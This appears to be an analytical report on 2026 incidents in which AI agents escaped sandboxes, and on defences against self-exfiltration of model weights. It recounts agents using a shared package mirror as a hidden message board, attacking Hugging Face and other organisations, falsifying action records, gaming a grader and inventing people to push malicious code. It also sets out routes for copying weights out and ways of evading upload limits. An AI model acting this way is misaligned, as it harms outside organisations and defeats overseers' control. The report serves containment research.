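OpenAI says in its repair plan that blocking direct internet access was insufficient when workloads could reach "transitive paths" through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. A private link connects a company's network to a supplier's service without using the public internet. In 2024 OpenAI presented these links as a security measure because they kept its list of approved internet destinations short. They do reduce direct exposure, but the list doesn't include the systems at the far end of each link,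 and those systems may have internet access of their own.

OpenAI wrote the report after the breach and had an interest in presenting the original design as reasonable. The report describes what the company intended, and says the rules were stricter for some workloads than others. Still, the layout is ordinary, since package mirrors are common in large companies. OpenAI says it chose its controls to balance security and usefulness, given the threat as it understood it at the time.

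### How shared services join separate agents

Giving each run its own container keeps one agent's files and programs separate from another's, but it doesn't separate the agents inside a service that both can use.

In OpenAI's environment, many workloads used the same credential for Artifactory. Sharing a credential avoids the work of creating and revoking one for every short-lived container. But the service receives the same identity from every workload, so the credential alone can't show which agent made a request. Its permissions have to be wide enough for the workload that needs the most, and revoking it cuts off every workload at once. If the credential allows users to save files, an agent can also open files that other agents have saved.

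Agents began using the service in this way in May 2026. According to OpenAI, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The credential OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads in early July, but within days agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) helps explain why. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to hide users' activity from one another or to stop them from communicating. Agents on the same installation could see which packages others were fetching, even before any of them tried to make contact. The permissions needed to install packages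 were also enough to leave messages. Separate credentials would have made messages easier to trace to their senders, but the agents would still have had a shared place to leave messages.

Agents can also communicate through any other service that stores what its users put there, such as a job queue with visible job names, a wiki or a repository, even if they didn't plan to. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had written notes into shared systems, often as memory for themselves or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, and some inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the service to collaborate.

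Such links undermine the assumption that running thousands of agents in separate containers will keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. If one agent in a thousand finds a weakness and leaves a description of it where the others can read it, they can all use it. A monitor that examines each agent separately may also miss a project whose steps are spread across many agents.

A developer can reduce sharing by giving each run its own copy of a service and deleting the copy afterwards. This uses more computing power and storage, and every new copy of a package mirror starts empty unless someone fills it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment.

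### NIST's plan of an AI datacenter

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a more general description. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published it in July 2026 as draft guide SP 800-239 and invited comments until late September. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling and staff to other work. It adapts an earlier NIST plan for high-performance computing (HPC), the supercomputers scientists use for large simulations. Both divide the system into four zones.

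| Zone | Its job in an AI datacenter | Main differences from HPC |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Prepares data, trains models and runs inference | More specialised AI chips per machine, with faster memory and less precise arithmetic |
| Data storage | Keeps training data and models | Relies on object storage, which handles huge amounts of unsorted data cheaply, and exchanges more data with outside systems |
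| Access | Checks users' identities and connects the datacenter to other networks | Adds an AI gateway, which routes, filters and logs requests to models |
| Management | Configures and monitors the system | More monitoring, logging and checks on compliance with rules |

The changes to storage and access matter more for security than the differences in chips and arithmetic, which mostly affect speed. An AI datacenter that serves the public answers a constant stream of outside requests, and may fetch documents from other systems to do so. It also has machines dedicated to moving large amounts of data in and out quickly. These are useful for importing training data, but would also be useful to an intruder trying to steal the weights. For some high-security datacenters, the draft suggests limiting transfer speeds in both directions.

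Guo and Tomlinson also note that an AI gateway may sit inside the computing zone, for example to serve agents. It would then do much the same job as the shared inference service in Shlegeris's design. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a critical chokepoint that operators should monitor rigorously.

The four zones protect the weights less well from an agent than from an outside attacker. Inference runs in the computing zone, and an agent's experiments normally would too. An outside attacker has to get through the access zone first, while an agent's code may start in the same zone as the machines that hold the weights. The boundary between the execution server and the inference server therefore lies inside a single zone, and the draft's plan doesn't show it.

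One of its recommendations, "zero trust", would apply there, though. A zero-trust system is designed on the assumption that intruders may already be inside, so it checks every request, including those from its own machines. This would make it harder for an agent to move from one service to the next. It would help less where many agents share an identity, or where a service accepts the agent's request and has permission to carry it out.

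The draft hardly treats the model as a possible adversary. It mostly discusses models as property that people might steal or sabotage, or as software they might manipulate with misleading prompts. Its discussion of container escapes concerns a "malicious actor" on shared hardware. A section on insiders begins with employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their access, then adds in one sentence that the autonomy of AI agents makes them "insiders" as well. The draft doesn't say what such an agent might do or which controls would stop it. It recommends human approval for critical actions, but its example is the accidental release of the wrong model.

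Three months later, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or security measures. Actions that an outsider caused by planting instructions don't count as uninstructed. The guidance explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary security incident a computer system is the target.

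NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend making infrastructure single-use where possible and limiting communication between agents to the intended channels. They advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and misconfigurations. They also ask developers to map the ways an agent could communicate without permission or keep a lasting foothold, especially any that would let it copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

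## Escape from the execution environment

A sandbox escape happens when an agent's code reaches systems outside the environment meant to confine it. The code can do this from inside its container, for example if it can make a package mirror contact a forbidden address. A sandboxed agent would normally have to escape before it could copy its developer's weights or run a model unmonitored.

### How far an escape goes

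Escapes differ in how much they give the agent. The table separates three degrees.

| Degree of escape | What the agent gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | It can download material and send out any data it has | The weights, which are normally on other machines |
| Reaching other internal systems | It can send requests to services its task didn't need | Permission, because the systems that hold the weights should refuse a caller without the right credential |
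| Administrator control of an internal system | It can read and change that system and use the credentials stored there | Control of any system those credentials don't open |

None of these gives an agent the weights by itself. Administrator control comes closest, but it is limited to a particular system. An agent that controls the package mirror can read everything on it, but there is no reason to store the weights there. Control of the inference cluster, or of a secrets store containing the key to the weights, would be far more serious. An agent may also have weights without escaping, if its experiment needs a copy on the execution server. Internet access could then be enough to get that copy out.

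It also matters whether there was a boundary to break. If a developer forgets to block the internet, an agent can connect to it without any special skill or intention of getting out. The developer would have found this gap by checking the settings. An agent that breaks a working boundary has found a weakness that its developer probably didn't know about, often after the system has refused it at least once.

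### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Over about two months, agents reached all three degrees of escape.

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, to measure the most its models could do. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

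**The shared package service.** The trouble began on May 8 during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but its container had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to get the files through Artifactory, the company's package mirror. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet this way, partly with the help of notes that agents were leaving for one another in Artifactory. Their containers were intact and direct connections were still blocked, but Artifactory was making the connections for them.

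On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. Within days they were running their own commands on it. They kept control until their heavy traffic brought the service down late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which erased the notes. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet through the replacement less than two days after it came online.

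**The message board.** OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in Artifactory. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. METR reports that by July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

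On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead. Other agents had already reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox.

**Third parties.** The agents found an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, that did not require a login. They took over the customer's container and used it to run code outside OpenAI with fuller internet access. Modal says its own platform remained secure. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

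The next day, agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers that handle Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator or similarly deep access in several clusters. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Many had already stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why.

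**The research cluster.** Agents regained administrator control of Artifactory on July 13. On July 19, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, took control of it again with material that earlier agents had left there. They then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. They also read 956 entries in a secrets store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't list model weights among what the agents obtained. It says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in that attack.

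None of this raised the agents' test scores. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Agents on the message board had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the grader would reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they had.

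### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had three chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 27, the day after agents took control of Artifactory, a monitoring tool detected one or more of them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept control of Artifactory for another week.

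The July 5 investigation found an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI fixed the known weakness and reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. This closed one route, but the replacement service still had an internet connection and let agents leave messages. OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test with models that had learned to look for such routes. Treating the compromise as a software fault was reasonable but incomplete, because it did not explain why agents were attacking the service.

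OpenAI did not immediately connect the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files only after the alert of July 19. The two companies then matched these to credentials stolen in the attack, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21.

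Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner. These models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read this reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, which makes it a favourable test of the monitors. A page would have helped only if the people receiving it had stopped the run, which the staff on call in June chose not to do.

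### The investigation by METR and Redwood

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's investigation. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back to examine more data. The three investigators interviewed nine researchers, took no payment, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

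The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. That period excluded the first escapes in May and the takeover of the research cluster on July 19, so the account of those events relies on OpenAI's own statements. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves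 because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts, most of which came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They are suitable for reconstructing the attack but provide little information about the many thousands of agents that never found the board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That figure is not an estimate of the share of all agents that would attack a third party.

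The investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

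In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could have missed more careful falsification.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. METR's account of the agents' reasoning and collaboration in those few days is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's alone, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

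### Other escapes and cases with no boundary

Several other organisations disclosed incidents in 2026 that sound similar. In some of them, agents had no boundary to break.

| Case | State of the boundary | What the agents did outside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym agents | Broken | Broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Broken | Posted research results on a public website |
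| Claude Mythos Preview | Broken, on instruction | Contacted a researcher and published details of the escape |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Missing by mistake | Broke into several organisations' systems |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Missing by mistake | Broke into another company's systems |
| AISI's evaluation | Left open on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code in public software |

The case closest to everyday AI research comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model that staff were using internally for long tasks. The model had found a better way to adjust the learning rate when training a small language model. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system. But the training project's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the sandbox blocked outside access.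 The model spent about an hour finding a way through the sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. OpenAI says earlier models had given up at this point. It paused internal access to the model after this and other new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with more monitoring.

Claude Mythos Preview also escaped from a restricted environment, but Anthropic had told it to try. It got out during an internal safety test and messaged the researcher in charge, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The escape is much weaker evidence of what the model would do unprompted than of what it could do when asked, although the model also published details of its success online.

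OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found its other incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on.

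In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

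These agents reached the internet but not Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, which were not connected to the test machines. The agents instead harmed other organisations, and neither of the first two that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

Meta's case seems to have had the same cause. The company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that Irregular had inadvertently given one of its models internet access. In comments to Reuters carried by Shepparton News, Irregular described this as the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and said it involved no "sandbox escape". Meta said in a statement that its model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, so the model did break into an outside system, though it didn't break out of its own sandbox. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing and containment.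 Those questions are fair, but they need to cover Meta's contractors as well as its own machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

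No agent in AISI's exercise tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The 10 runs are therefore evidence about how agents use access they already have, rather than how often they escape. They also don't provide a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its network and stopped every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

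It is easier to add a boundary that was never set up than to fix one that an agent can break through. In Irregular's environments, someone needed to test whether internet access was really off. OpenAI had blocked internet access, but its agents found weaknesses in Artifactory, a shared service, that Artifactory's developer didn't know about. Checking OpenAI's settings might have raised doubts about the shared service, but would not have revealed those weaknesses. OpenAI has since moved towards several independent layers of isolation.

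### Faulty tests or misaligned agents

People who have studied these incidents disagree about whether the main fault lay in the tests or in the models. Ross McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He thinks the outcome of such cases still depends on long-established principles of computer security.

Good evidence suggests that the test conditions made the agents' behavior worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and checks that it uses in its products. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's standard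 scaffold and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

That large reduction shows that instructions can restrain the tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency is gone. A hundredfold reduction in an attack by 700 agents would still leave about seven. This is a rough illustration, since seven agents might never have found one another. But a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents can't ignore rare behaviour.

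Other evidence suggests that the models themselves were part of the cause. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. A second stopped over the same concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents in the same environment refused to take part, so the environment can't fully explain why others did.

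METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for it, and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

The training history makes the two explanations harder to separate. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Some were rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader accepted the result. The task was faulty, but any tendency it strengthened would have stayed with the model in other environments, including those without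 the fault.

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it believed the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after a fuller investigation and now finds two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

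The change is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that had originally stopped by itself continued the attack in most of its reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

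Anthropic also built a simulated test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models took such actions only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but argues that it wouldn't have changed how Claude behaves when another protection fails. Isolation might also have concealed the problem, since Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A developer could have fixed every network setting and released the same model without knowing it was misaligned.

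On this evidence, the faulty tests explain how the agents got as far as they did, and the models' training explains much of why they kept going. AISI's findings fit this. Errors in its instructions led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which probably encouraged misconduct, but agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The behavior of OpenAI's long-running model is even harder to blame on a hacking test, because the model was doing ordinary AI research and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It broke out of its sandbox to follow a project's instructions for submitting results.

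## Self-exfiltration: copying the model's weights out

A model self-exfiltrates when it gets a copy of its own weights out of its developer's control. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer can't stop it by cancelling a credential or switching off a server. An agent that has only escaped its sandbox is easier to stop, because it still needs the developer's inference server for each new decision. After OpenAI ended a test run in July 2026, the agent in that run could make no more decisions, even if code it had left on another company's server kept running.

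### What counts as self-exfiltration

Sandbox escape concerns what the agent's code can reach, while self-exfiltration concerns where the weights end up, and either can happen without the other. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes, but there is no public evidence that their weights were copied out. An agent with a copy of its own weights and permission to upload files could send the weights out without escaping its sandbox.

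In ordinary theft, a spy, criminal or dishonest employee takes the weights for their own purposes. The thief might use an agent, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads, but the plan is still the thief's.

An agent might also copy another model's weights, such as those of a successor it is helping to train. The developer would lose control of a valuable model, but the agent would be no freer than before. During development, it can be unclear which weights are the agent's own, because a training run saves many checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training). A checkpoint from slightly earlier in the run would behave almost identically to the agent, so it makes sense to treat it as the same model.

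Some cases are harder to classify:

| Case | Self-exfiltration? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies its weights to another of the developer's machines | No | The developer can still delete the copy |
| An agent persuades an employee to send its weights out | Yes | The model caused the copying, even though a person did it |
| An agent trains a smaller model on its own outputs and sends that out | No | The weights that leave belong to a different model |
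| An agent runs its scaffold elsewhere but still calls the developer's inference server | No | The developer can refuse the requests |

The first case depends on who controls the copy, not where it is stored. Developers often rent computing, so their weights may legitimately be stored in another company's datacenter, in an account that the developer can lock. If an agent copied the weights to an account it had opened at the same datacenter, that would still count as self-exfiltration.

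An employee could help a model get past most of the technical barriers. But if the employee already wanted to leak the weights and only asked an agent for advice, that would be theft rather than self-exfiltration. Investigators might struggle to tell which had happened, particularly if the idea developed over a long series of conversations.

Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, passes on some of the larger model's abilities without copying any weights. The smaller model would probably be less capable and might not share the original's hidden aims. A misaligned system might still try this if it couldn't copy its own weights, so a developer has reason to guard against it even though it falls outside the definition of self-exfiltration.

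An agent that moves only its scaffold needs a working credential for the inference server, which makes this closer to a rogue deployment. It could instead connect the scaffold to a publicly available model and instruct that model to pursue the same aims. The new agent would be only as capable as the public model, but no weights would have to leave the developer.

### What a model would need

A model needs four things to copy itself out and keep running, and a defender has to deny it only one of them.

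An agent normally exchanges only text with the inference server, so it has no more access to its model's weights than a customer does. To exfiltrate them, it would need a copy on its execution server, control of a machine that holds them, or a credential for the storage where the developer keeps them.

Copying the weights out requires a path with enough capacity. A large model may have a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1 terabyte. A connection that is fast enough for web pages and software packages may be far too slow for a file this large, or the transfer may attract attention.

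The model needs somewhere to send the weights. Shlegeris thought in 2024 that this might be a bit tricky, and remarked that he had no outside server himself where he could immediately send a giant file. The events of July 2026 make this obstacle look weaker. OpenAI reports that its agents found a publicly exposed credential for someone else's account on a storage platform, and used the account to hold files from July 9 to 13. They also stored data in public Hugging Face datasets. These files were much smaller than a set of weights. The largest for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. A free account, or one that belongs to someone else, might not accept a thousand times as much data.

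Finally, it needs hardware that can run the model. The chips have to hold the weights in memory, so a 1-terabyte model would need at least seven chips with 150 gigabytes each, connected by fast links, plus memory for the text it was processing. It would also need compatible inference software, which is tiny compared with the weights.

The developer controls access to the weights and the path out, but has little influence over storage and hardware elsewhere. A copy could also sit in storage for months until someone, or another agent, found hardware to run it. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on preventing the weights from leaving.

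### Three routes out

Shlegeris describes three ways an agent working inside an AI developer could copy its own weights out. The attacks start from different components, so they need different defences.

| Route | Components involved | Shlegeris's view |
|---|---|---|
| The agent already has the weights | Execution server and the internet | Hard to carry out in any straightforward way |
| The agent takes over an inference server | Execution server, inference server and the internet | Should be pretty simple to prevent |
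| The agent changes code that the developer installs | Code repository, inference server, perhaps the scaffold server, and the internet | The simplest version is easy to prevent, but probably the best route without employees' help |

**Weights on the execution server.** The agent doesn't have to break into anything to reach the weights, because the developer has put them on the server for an experiment. Shlegeris still considers this route hard, mainly because the agent would have to send out terabytes, and even an experiment that needs the internet has no obvious reason to send that much. His argument depends on the developer limiting how much data the server can send. If the developer only restricts which sites the agent may visit, the agent could send the weights to an approved site that accepts uploads.

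**A compromised inference server.** The inference server always has the weights, so it is a natural target. An agent could attack it only if the execution server could connect to it in ways the developer hadn't intended. Shlegeris thinks a developer can prevent this fairly simply by securing the execution server's outgoing connections and the inference server's incoming ones.

That now looks a little optimistic, because an indirect path like the one through OpenAI's package mirror could get around both restrictions. But a developer can let an inference server communicate with far fewer systems than a package mirror does.

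**Altered code.** The agent submits a code change that makes one of the other servers send the weights out, and the developer installs it. An inference server has no reason to open connections to the internet, so the developer can simply forbid them, which blocks the most obvious version of this attack. However, a change could first move the weights to the scaffold server, which may have internet access. The rule against outgoing connections is also often a setting in a file, and some companies keep such files in the same repository their agents edit.

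Shlegeris thinks that changing the codebase or infrastructure is probably the best way for a model to exfiltrate itself without help from employees, at least at a company where AI systems do most of the work. An agent that writes code all day doesn't have to do anything unusual to submit a change.

All three routes end with a very large amount of data leaving the developer's network. Limiting that traffic could therefore work against any of them, including variants nobody has thought of.

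### The arithmetic of upload limits

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so a 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer allows only 10 gigabytes to leave each day, sending it takes 100 days.

The daily limit allows an average of just under 1 megabit per second, about a thousandth of the faster connection's speed. Transfer time grows in proportion to the model's size, so 10 terabytes would take about 22 hours on the fast connection and 1,000 days under the limit. A security team might easily miss a suspicious transfer that lasts two hours, but it has a much better chance of noticing one that lasts 100 days.

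The limit only helps against an agent that has taken over a server if it is enforced somewhere the server can't change. On July 19, for example, agents used stolen credentials to create connection points in OpenAI's cloud account that potentially exposed part of its internal container service to internet traffic. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from altering their own network boundaries.

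### Greenblatt's case for limiting uploads

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) argues that limiting outgoing data might stop an attacker from stealing a model's weights, even if the attacker has completely taken over the inference servers, because the weights are so large. No practical limit would protect smaller secrets, such as a password or a dissident's emails, which can be sent out in an instant.

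The difficulty is that those servers also have to send replies to customers, so the limit can't be lower than the volume of legitimate text. Greenblatt therefore compares the size of a model with all the text it will generate during its lifetime. He expects the two to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other for a company's most powerful model, for economic reasons:

1. If a developer expected a model to process vastly more text in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger model. So the text processed in use should be no more than ten or a hundred times the training text, and may be less.
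2. Under a common rule for spending a training budget efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, developers train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. So the number of tokens processed in use may be roughly comparable to the number of parameters.
3. Much of that text consists of prompts, which customers send in. Only the replies have to leave.

The developer can also compress the replies. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs on both sides of the boundary. It predicts each next token of the reply, and the inference side sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. The inference side sends less data when the weaker model imitates the stronger one more closely.

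Greenblatt illustrates this with an imagined future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for everyone on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each come to 800 trillion tokens. If each token compresses to a tenth of a bit, the books take up about 10 terabytes, so an attacker who used all of that traffic would get a tenth of the model. But Greenblatt thought that much compression unlikely without further measures. In a small experiment, his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself.

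Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing replies and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. However, an attacker in control of the datacenter could compress the weights too, or distil them into a smaller model there, although Greenblatt expects the distillation to be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips.

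For an agent doing AI research, where the upload limit is placed matters as much as its size. A limit around the inference servers doesn't restrict uploads of a copy of the weights stored on an execution server outside it. Greenblatt suggests nested zones, with the weights in an inner datacenter and the company's researchers in a second zone around it. Research data rarely has to leave the second zone, so the developer could restrict uploads from there as well. The agents' execution servers would fit in that zone.

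### Later work on limits and detection

A limit on outgoing data still leaves some room for legitimate traffic, and an attacker might try to hide weights in it. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes flagging replies with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts badly. Ordinary replies are fairly predictable, whereas weights disguised as replies should look much more random.

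*Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests how far compression could lower the limit on outgoing data. It starts from rough estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 terabyte. An attacker who used all the outgoing capacity could therefore copy the model out in about a day. The table applies the paper's measured compression to this example.

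| How replies leave the datacenter | Size compared with plain text | Shortest time to copy out 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 1 day |
| Compressed using a general language model | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Compressed using a model adapted to the topic | 9% | 11 days |
| Rewritten as briefly as possible | About 3% | 33 days |
| Reduced to ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 days to 4.6 years |

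The rows are not strictly comparable because they come from different kinds of text. The second and third rows are for real conversations with chatbots, reproduced word for word. The fourth is for mathematics and coding answers, where the meaning is preserved but the wording is not.

In the last method, a weaker model outside the datacenter attempts the problem, asks the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

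These results favour the weaker of Greenblatt's two claims. The stronger one requires a model's lifetime output to be smaller than its weights. At 1 terabyte a day, six months of use would produce about 180 terabytes of text, which would have to shrink 180-fold to match a 1-terabyte model. The best method that keeps every word shrank text about 11-fold. So compression mainly gives the security team more time.

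The times in the table are also the worst case for the defender, because they assume the attacker uses all the capacity. That would leave none for replies, and customers would notice at once. If the attacker could take only 1% without anyone noticing, the 11 days would become about three years. However, the limit has to be above average traffic to handle busy periods, and an attacker might use the spare capacity.

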